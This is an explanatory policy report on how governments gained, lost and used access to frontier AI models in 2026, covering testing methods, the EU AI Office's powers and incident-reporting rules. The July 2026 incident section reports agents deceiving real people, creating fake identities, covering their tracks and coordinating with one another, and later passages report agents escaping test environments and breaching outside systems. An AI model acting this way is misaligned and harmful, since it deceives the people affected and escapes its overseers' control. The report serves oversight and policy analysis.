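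The Act was designed to supervise products, and two of its features limit its use for pre-deployment testing. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so the Office's clearest powers begin at about the time when the British institute would hope to have finished its tests. The Office also needs a reason to conduct an evaluation under Article 92 and must consult a board of representatives from the member states. It has no standing right to examine every new frontier model. A developer can still show the Office a model early, but only voluntarily, as under the British arrangement.

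### The American mixture of requests and export controls

The United States used a different power, export controls, which let a government stop sensitive goods and technology from going to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls the department's directive rare. Bloomberg later reported that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Americans also lost access, possibly because a company that serves millions of people online cannot easily check their nationality.

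The models came back on 1 July. According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to guardrails that would make it harder to abuse Fable 5's hacking abilities. At nearly the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of American organisations that the White House had approved, which it had not planned to do. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", Axios reported, citing The Information.

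The American system is officially voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly said it created no licensing requirement. A White House official told Quartz (2026) that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". But *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) argued in July that power over access had already moved from the companies to the government. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, went further and described the system as de facto licensing in the title of an article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

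"De facto" licensing seems a fair description of what happened in June and July. In a licensing system, a company needs permission to sell, the authority can attach conditions, and a company that sells without permission loses its market. Anthropic lost its market until it accepted conditions, and OpenAI accepted a list of approved customers before it had lost anything. The process lacked the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that make licensing tolerable for those subject to it. The companies could not know in advance what would satisfy the government, and outsiders could not judge whether it treated them alike.

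The framework that followed did not fill the gap. Companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials in Washington on 4 August to review a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with companies that might take part. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the framework would cover only closed models. That excludes open-weight models, whose release cannot be reversed, and gives developers that dislike the review another reason to publish their weights.

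It was also unclear which officials would use the access. Some people in the administration thought the June order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gizmodo. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models inside government, but it was uncertain whether it would be free to publish its findings. Only a week earlier, OpenAI had called for the centre to be strengthened, so at least one developer preferred a capable, permanent tester to improvised decisions.

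Export controls let a government control where a model goes, but they don't require anyone to explain how the model works or let officials test it. The American government got companies to cooperate by bargaining with them after they had seen that it could harm them. This approach worked quickly, but it is only available to a country that hosts the developers.

### How the UK lost access in autumn 2026

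On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the British institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Anthropic announced that the model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff did not have the model.

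On 22 September, the day Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations in New York, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

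The Politico story relied on one senior official and one other person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official said American systems should be secure before partners saw the models. This is a serious reason, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software endangers anyone who has not yet fixed theirs, and a few weeks' head start could matter. The official also gave a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", and described the practice as existing policy for every new frontier model, but Anthropic had previously included the institute in its pre-release tests.

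*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute. It is less clear whether OpenAI had also held models back.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which used a Reuters account of the story, American developers could again show the British government their models early without getting into trouble in Washington. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) adds that the change followed private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and also covered models from Google DeepMind.

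Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, at least 32 days from the first report that Anthropic had withheld it. The institute could regain access to future models after the reversal, but Opus 5.5 had by then been on sale for 19 days, so it was too late to warn anyone about that model before its release.

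British ministers responded with firmer language but did not change their legal position. In a speech the day after the Telegraph's story, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". At the end of November the government was still relying on requests. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) describes Burnham as asking the companies for transparency and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

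### Goodwill against compulsion

Supporters of voluntary access argue that companies share more when nobody forces them to. A law that requires access to a programming interface or a set of documents cannot easily make an engineer mention something odd she noticed, because officials do not know to ask about it. The best evidence for this view is the British institute's record, which includes tests of a frontier model without its cyber safeguards. By contrast, the EU's first known step was to ask for information.

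The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the British institute had almost three years to hire specialists and earn trust before the EU's enforcement powers began. Skilled testers would probably get better cooperation under either system. American agreements also multiplied in May 2026, just as officials were discussing clearance for new models, which suggests that pressure can increase sharing. Companies can still volunteer more than a law requires. If they are wary of a body that can fine them, as CFG thought they might be, a government can keep the institute separate from the regulator.

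The case for requiring access by law is that voluntary cooperation can stop. In autumn 2026, Washington interrupted the work of an allied government's institute with a request, without needing a statute or a court order. Anthropic had worked with the institute for years but appears to have complied. It had good reason to, since the export directive had come three months earlier. A British law would have given the company a reason to refuse, or at least to tell Washington that agreeing would break the law in another large market.

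In his speech, Narayan argued that laws are useless without expert institutions, noting that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until the government appointed four inspectors in 1833 to enforce them. Those inspectors also had a legal right to enter the factories. The AI Security Institute has far more expertise than they did, but it can access AI models only when developers agree.

A government's legal power over a foreign developer depends on the developer's sales in its market. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and fines based on worldwide turnover are large enough to matter. A developer can respond by releasing its model late in the EU or not at all, but that would be expensive in such a large market. A small country like Singapore has less leverage, because its own businesses would suffer first if the developer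 withheld the model. The UK has an advantage that most countries lack because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

The case is harder if the developer's own government forbids what the foreign law requires. If the EU had demanded access to Fable 5 in June 2026, when American export controls barred foreign nationals from using it, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments. It would almost certainly have followed American law, because its staff and most of its computers are in the United States, and kept the model out of Europe until the dispute was over. This would have given Europeans some protection from the model, but they would have learned nothing about it. Schwab and colleagues report a broader form of this objection from Leicht, who argues that international rules cannot bind an American government that treats control over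 its own AI industry as a strategic necessity.

Even so, a legal duty to give access would make it harder for a foreign government to block that access. Because the British institute relied on goodwill for access to Mythos 5.1, Washington only had to ask for it to be withheld. Overriding a legal duty would have required a formal order, which the company could have challenged and Britain could have openly protested. The institute might still not have gotten access, but the refusal would have been a public dispute between the two governments from the first day. Instead, British officials confirmed it to a news agency two weeks after the institute had been left out.

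## How institutes test models and what the tests show

Once an institute can run a model, it has to turn a general worry, such as that the model will help hackers, into tasks it can set and score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in detail how it did this when it compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models in July 2026.

### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI could not use real companies to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack with little human help, so its staff wrote substitute tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short exercises, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest eight usually need an expert with more than ten years' experience.

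AISI also used "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Testers then try to get the model to perform at its best, which they call elicitation, so that a lack of tools or time does not hide what it can do. AISI gave each model five attempts at every exercise, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs on the range, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

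AISI scored models on the exercises by the share they solved, and on the range by the average number of steps they completed. It then looked for older closed models with similar scores. On the exercises, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. On the range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The headline gap of four to seven months comes from these two comparisons.

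The headline finding fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, the study's other open-weight model, less well. It was five months behind on the exercises, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking in its own time. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It is also hard to tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

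A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, so a weaker model may be more of a threat than its average score suggests.

The last step is to report the results. If the model is closed and unreleased, the developer can use them to strengthen its safeguards, and officials can prepare. These open-weight models were already public, so AISI wrote its published findings mainly for people who defend computer networks. Those defenders have a few months before today's best hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards.

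### Capability, red-teaming, safeguards and uplift

AISI's comparison was a capability test, which measures what a model can do when as little as possible limits it. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections prevent misuse, and an uplift study measures what people can do with the model that they could not do without it.

The American centre, then still called CAISI, also examined GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The centre's job includes assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports capability tests, red-teaming and safeguard tests. The model did much better on some of these than on others.

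CAISI measured capability with several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One was ExploitBench, built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model had to build the most powerful attack it could. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, against 57 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, as AISI had after its short exercises. The four-month figure is more credible because the two institutes reached the same conclusion using largely different tasks.

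The red-teaming tested for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent will read. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used software that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American models. This second experiment covered only one malicious task and one route of attack, so it supports a fairly narrow conclusion.

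For the safeguard tests, CAISI turned on the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters, which it had turned off for the capability tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks and stated no such purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI recorded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave but did not check accuracy, so the biology result shows weak safeguards but not how much the answers would help anyone.

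None of these tests measures uplift. A model might answer hard questions about biology and still be of little use to a novice who cannot handle the equipment. To measure uplift, researchers would normally assign people at random to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task and compare their success rates.

Such studies need many people. Suppose 20 percent of participants succeed with a search engine alone and 30 percent succeed when they also have the model. By the standard formula, researchers need about 290 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each person must spend days in a laboratory, the study is expensive, and developers may have replaced the model before it ends. The methods are also unsettled. NIST requests public comments on a draft guide to them in *Towards Best Practices for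 Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### Inspect, the shared software

AISI's free testing software, Inspect, saves institutes from writing the same code repeatedly. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that puts each task to the model and gives it any tools it needs, and a "scorer" that marks the result. A tester can change the model while keeping the tasks and the scorer the same. Inspect also records each run so staff can read what the model did.

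Inspect includes a ready-made agent for tasks with many steps. The model reasons about what to do, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it finishes or reaches its limit. CAISI used this agent to test DeepSeek V4 Pro and rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect for the work on GLM-5.2. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

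Evaluators can use the same software and still get different scores. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, tend to be lower than those of other evaluators. CAISI thinks the likely reasons are differences in the instructions to the model, the software around it and the number of tokens allowed. To compare results, testers have to agree on these settings as well as on the tasks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge".

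### From many tests to one number

CAISI combines scores from different benchmarks with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model has an even chance of solving the task. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

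In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used private tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, DeepSeek's model scored 74 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 60. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that favoured its model, the model may have seen public questions in training, or PortBench may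 measure a skill that the model lacks.

A single number hides differences between subjects. CAISI's eight-month gap for DeepSeek's model covers five fields, including mathematics and natural science, while AISI's five-month gap comes only from short hacking exercises, so both could be right. The cyber results are more useful to a minister worried about cyberattacks, because strong mathematics results can raise the overall score of a model that is mediocre at hacking.

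### The incident of July 2026

The test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people was meant to compare two cyber ranges. Staff ran seven models a total of 122 times and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. On 28 July, security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test, in ten of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer refused to approve the code,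 and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Dividing ten by 122 does not give the rate at which agents misbehave, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, because an agent had left messages and instructions online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge within the rules, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour.

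The incident is good evidence that these models can deceive real people without being told to when pursuing a task, but much weaker evidence about ordinary use, where developers' filters are on. AISI plans to limit internet access more tightly, monitor each run while it is under way, and check that the intended solution works. It also plans to have METR, the independent evaluator, review the incident. The American centre has since issued its own practices for preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, according to NIST.

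### What the tests can miss

Tests give stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a simulated network, for example, might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time. CAISI found that Z.ai's recommended prompt raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent. AISI says that its own comparison probably slightly underestimates open-weight models, because its staff did not tune the set-up for them.

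*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports another July test, in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack in 41 ExploitBench tasks. Even with no successes, the true success rate could be as high as 7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, if those tasks were a random sample of similar flaws. That rate might be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of flaws.

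A success can also overstate what a model is able to do. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the goal that was built in deliberately. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once given a way in. A bank's network would be much harder to attack. A model can also earn points without the skill being tested, for instance by finding the answer somewhere instead of working it out. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* mentions a write-up of how models cheat in tests of agents, based partly on the centre's own experience.

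A model that recognises a test may behave better, but it might also behave worse because it thinks the people in the exercise are fictional. AISI has mixed evidence about what the agents believed in the July test, and cannot say when they understood that their actions were real. More realistic tests would reduce this problem, but access to the open internet, which made the July test more realistic, also made it more dangerous.

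Test sets age quickly too. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two American models show which benchmarks still distinguish between them (scores in percent):

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
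| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics scores are so close to the maximum that they are almost useless for telling which model is better. Scores on The Last Ones are also approaching the maximum. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed it, and the best did so in six or seven attempts out of ten. Models also change quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, five weeks after CAISI's assessment of its predecessor.

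Institutes can keep a test useful for longer by making its questions secret. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with image analysis. However, outsiders cannot check whether a secret question is fair or its answer correct. Using both public and private tests, as CAISI does, at least lets readers compare the two.

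### What national rules say about testing

Governments often write about testing but seldom require it. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found 136 provisions, across sixteen of them, on evaluating general-purpose AI or verifying claims about it. Only six of these provisions are in binding law.

Four of those six require someone to carry out or undergo a check. Two of the four, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, apply to the company that built the model. The study is inconsistent about the Korean article, because its summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Korea is best treated as a borderline case.

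Ninety of the 136 provisions allow or require self-assessment, 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, and some allow either. Self-assessment has some value because a developer knows its model better than anyone else does, but the developer can also choose easy tests or stop testing after a good result. DeepSeek's benchmark results show how far a developer's account can differ from an outsider's, even if nobody was dishonest.

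The provisions name sixteen kinds of check, most often safety testing, but usually give no benchmark, threshold or definition of failure. A company could run one weak test, get a worrying result and still truthfully say that it had tested its model. Benchmarks age quickly, which is a reasonable excuse for leaving numbers out of a statute, but a regulator could set the pass mark in guidance and update it every few months.

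The rules also rarely mention some of the most informative tests. Only two provisions mention human uplift, one in the EU's Code of Practice and one in AISI's 2024 description of its methods. Four mention testing whether people can stop or override a system, three of them in an assessment framework from the Australian state of New South Wales and one in India's AI guidelines.

### Four ways of getting a model tested

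Schwab and colleagues sort the main approaches into four groups. Only the EU falls into the strictest group, which imposes a binding duty on developers, backed by penalties. But the AI Act doesn't require providers to use an outside tester.

In the UK, Canada and Japan, the state tests models or builds the capacity to do so, and developers take part by agreement. Canada promised in its 2026 strategy to expand its institute, and its national research council has advertised for people to evaluate frontier models. Japan adds pressure through government purchasing by requiring suppliers of generative AI to have their systems checked before release and again after a major model update. A Japanese expert told researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so the lack of a legal duty may matter less there than in Britain.

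Singapore and India publish testing methods but do not require anyone to use them. Singapore's testing kits are the most developed example, and its government has also committed to testing frontier models itself. In India, a committee has proposed red-teaming and independent audits for financial companies, but its proposals are not yet rules. Voluntary methods help only with companies that already want to test their AI.

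In Australia and the United Arab Emirates, the bodies that require AI tests already have authority over the organisations concerned for other reasons. The Emirati central bank, for example, expects licensed financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. New South Wales requires its own agencies to use its assessment framework, which covers whether a system resists being shut down and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. These questions are more searching than those in most national rules, but they apply only to AI that the state's agencies use.

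The United States, which was not in the study, has taken a similar approach. CAISI agreed with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies choose AI systems. A purchaser can require a test without a new law, though a developer that does not need the contract can decline.

The bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, an idea borrowed from financial supervision and product standards. Peru, South Africa, Switzerland and Taiwan have no provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI.

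## Who can act on what a test or an incident reveals

In most countries, the people who test AI models cannot order anyone to act on the results. Schwab and colleagues found a safety or evaluation institute in eleven of their twenty jurisdictions. Only one of these bodies, the EU AI Office, has enforcement powers, meaning legal authority to demand information, order changes, impose fines or stop a release.

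Other parts of government do have enforcement powers. Nearly half of the 144 public bodies in the study hold them, but most of those are older regulators of a particular sector or subject. Of the 31 bodies that governments created for AI, only four have them: the EU AI Office, two Emirati bodies, and a Kenyan AI commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

### One finding in three jurisdictions

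Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations when an outside tester finds that the model can take over the controls of a simulated power grid. The developer sees no reason to delay the release. Its staff say that the simulation had no defenders and filters on the public version will block such requests. They could be right on both points, since success in a simulation can overstate real ability.

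In the EU, a tester contracted by a developer normally reports to that developer. The developer must assess and reduce the risk. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it must also describe that work in a "Model Report" for the AI Office. The developer then decides whether to release the model, because the AI Act has no approval stage for general-purpose models. Once the model is on the market, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

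Officials probably could not step in before a model's release, because the Act exempts pre-market testing, although Stan describes the Commission as able to evaluate models at that stage.

In the UK, the AI Security Institute would know about the problem only if the developer had given it the model or shared the result. The institute could brief ministers and argue its case with the developer's engineers. A minister could warn the grid's operators and ask the developer to delay the release, but no law would let the minister stop it.

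Singapore's institute depends on the developer in the same way. IMDA would hear of the finding quickly but could not make a foreign developer change its model. The government's practical option would be to help Singapore's electricity companies prepare.

| | EU | UK | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear of the finding | The AI Office, through a Model Report, if the developer signed the Code | Nobody | Nobody |
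| Who decides on the release | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What officials can order | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall, once the model is on the market | Nothing from the developer | Nothing from the developer |

A developer that ignores the warning therefore risks an order and a fine in the EU, but in the other two jurisdictions it mainly risks damaging its reputation and losing the government's goodwill.

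Across the twenty jurisdictions, fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing systemic risk require anyone to share the result with a named authority, and about 65 percent expressly do not. This hardly matters when the assessor is a public authority, but most of the other provisions apply to companies, which can assess a risk honestly, find something alarming and tell no one.

A regulator would find few bans that fit the grid example. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern how people use AI, 24 concern what a system can do and 13 concern outcomes. None covers the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and none sets a level of capability at which it takes effect. More than half don't specify who should notice a breach. Bans on uses are easier to fit into existing criminal or online safety law, but officials can usually enforce them only after someone has misused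 the model.

### The EU AI Office's powers, step by step

The powers in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act form the middle of a process that leads from a suspicion to a penalty:

1. **A reason to look.** The Office may learn of a problem from an incident report, a complaint by a company that builds on the model, or press coverage. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send it a formal alert about a systemic risk.
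2. **Questions.** The Commission sends a request under Article 91, with a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect or misleading answers.
3. **Evaluation.** If the answers do not settle the matter, the Office can have the model tested under Article 92.
4. **Dialogue.** The Office can open a structured dialogue in which the company offers to fix the problem. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter.
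5. **Orders.** If dialogue fails, the Commission can use Article 93 to require changes or take the model off the market.
6. **Fines.** The Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties, withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring an order. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

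The Act caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Commission, not the Office alone, makes the most serious decisions. This gives its orders more authority, but it also means that recalling a leading American model would be a political decision as well as a technical one.

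### What the Office had done by late 2026

The Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026. Each was titled "Simple request for information", although Mätzler warns that they were less simple than the title suggests. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports more than thirty recipients and two lines of questioning, one about the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency.

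The Commission spoke more sharply in September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

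In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, disclosed that the Office had sent requests covering security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned two incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient.

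*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) calls this an investigation, but a request for information does not mean that the Office has found a breach. The Office may not even have jurisdiction, as *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. OpenAI has an obvious argument that it is exempt, because its agent escaped from a test and the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. If that argument succeeds, the Office's powers will not cover some of the most worrying behaviour yet seen, even when the victims are outside the company.

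None of these reports describes an evaluation, a fine or a restriction. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and a careful first case may be better than a quick one that a court overturns. But Anthropic and OpenAI together released at least four new models in the seven weeks between the first requests and Virkkunen's speech. An order about one model would be of limited use if its successor were already on sale with the same fault, so the Office may achieve more by changing how a company tests and contains all its models.

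### What an incident duty needs

Some dangers will appear only after testing, or during it, so a regulator also has to hear about things that go wrong. Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four elements:

- **An addressee:** the body that must receive the report.
- **A trigger:** the event that makes a report compulsory.
- **A deadline:** the time allowed for reporting.
- **A consequence:** what happens to a company that fails to report.

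If one is missing, nobody can reliably enforce the duty. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has all four. A company that discovers a serious enough breach of personal data must tell a named authority within 72 hours or risk a fine.

Few AI rules are as complete. The twenty jurisdictions have 27 provisions on reporting serious AI incidents, including some in guidance and in bills that have not passed. Nineteen specify no consequence for failing to report. Of the other eight, three carry fines, all under EU law. Two Brazilian provisions allow for corrective orders, and an Indian one removes an online platform's protection from liability for what its users post. The last two, also Indian, omit penalties by design.

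Only three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the EU AI Act and its amendments, and the third covers the use of generative AI in Brazil's courts. The EU requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days, so this duty is not among the three. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it: two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to fifteen for some other harms.

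Defining which events must be reported is probably the hardest part of writing a reporting rule. Many governments rely on reporting systems built for cyberattacks, financial crime or data breaches. These systems already establish who receives reports and how they are handled, and some set short deadlines. Guidelines from India's computer emergency response team, for example, require notice within six hours. But an AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported under any of these systems.

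No binding rule in the study requires companies to report near misses, which are events that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. The developer therefore both sees the problem first and decides whether anyone else should know. South Korea's voluntary guidance for financial companies comes closest to a requirement, asking them to tell their supervisor when an incident may occur. The EU's Code defines near misses but leaves the developer to judge whether one undermines its case that the model is safe.

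No jurisdiction requires a public body to combine reports from different companies. If three developers each saw their agents look for passwords in the same unexpected way, each report might look minor on its own. A regulator reading them together could recognise a common fault in how companies train agents.

A good argument for India's decision to avoid penalties is that companies that fear punishment may describe an incident vaguely or persuade themselves that they don't have to report it. But without any penalty, a company can stay silent about an embarrassing incident. A law could protect companies that report honestly and fine only those that conceal an incident or report it late.

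### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of the breach until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

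Australia had few legal means to demand an earlier warning. It has 45 provisions on general-purpose AI, more than any other jurisdiction in the study outside the EU, but only two concern serious incidents, and the one that applies to AI providers is guidance. Data breach laws were also unlikely to help much, because they usually require the organisation that holds the data to report breaches, and it can report only those it has noticed. In this case, the developer of the intruding agent was better placed to explain what had happened.

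If Australia had required developers to report any incident that caused death, serious injury or major disruption, OpenAI could still have argued that a breach with minor effects did not qualify. A reporting rule based on what the agent did, such as entering a government system without permission, would have covered the breach regardless of the damage. OpenAI's staff would also have found it easier to apply at the time, before they knew how much harm the agent had done.

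By November, the Australian government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to Information Age. It will have to decide who should enforce any new duties, because Australia's safety institute has no enforcement powers. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) mentions reports of similar attacks by AI agents on government bodies in the United States and Canada. Canada has an institute that evaluates models, but Schwab and colleagues found no duty there to report serious AI incidents.

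### The House of Commons proposals

The UK debate turned to enforcement in autumn 2026. On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Four developers, the AI Security Institute and senior officials answered questions later in the same session, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

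Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its first report from the inquiry. The report praises the institute's work but states that the institute "is not a regulator". The committee argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the state disagree about a model's safety.

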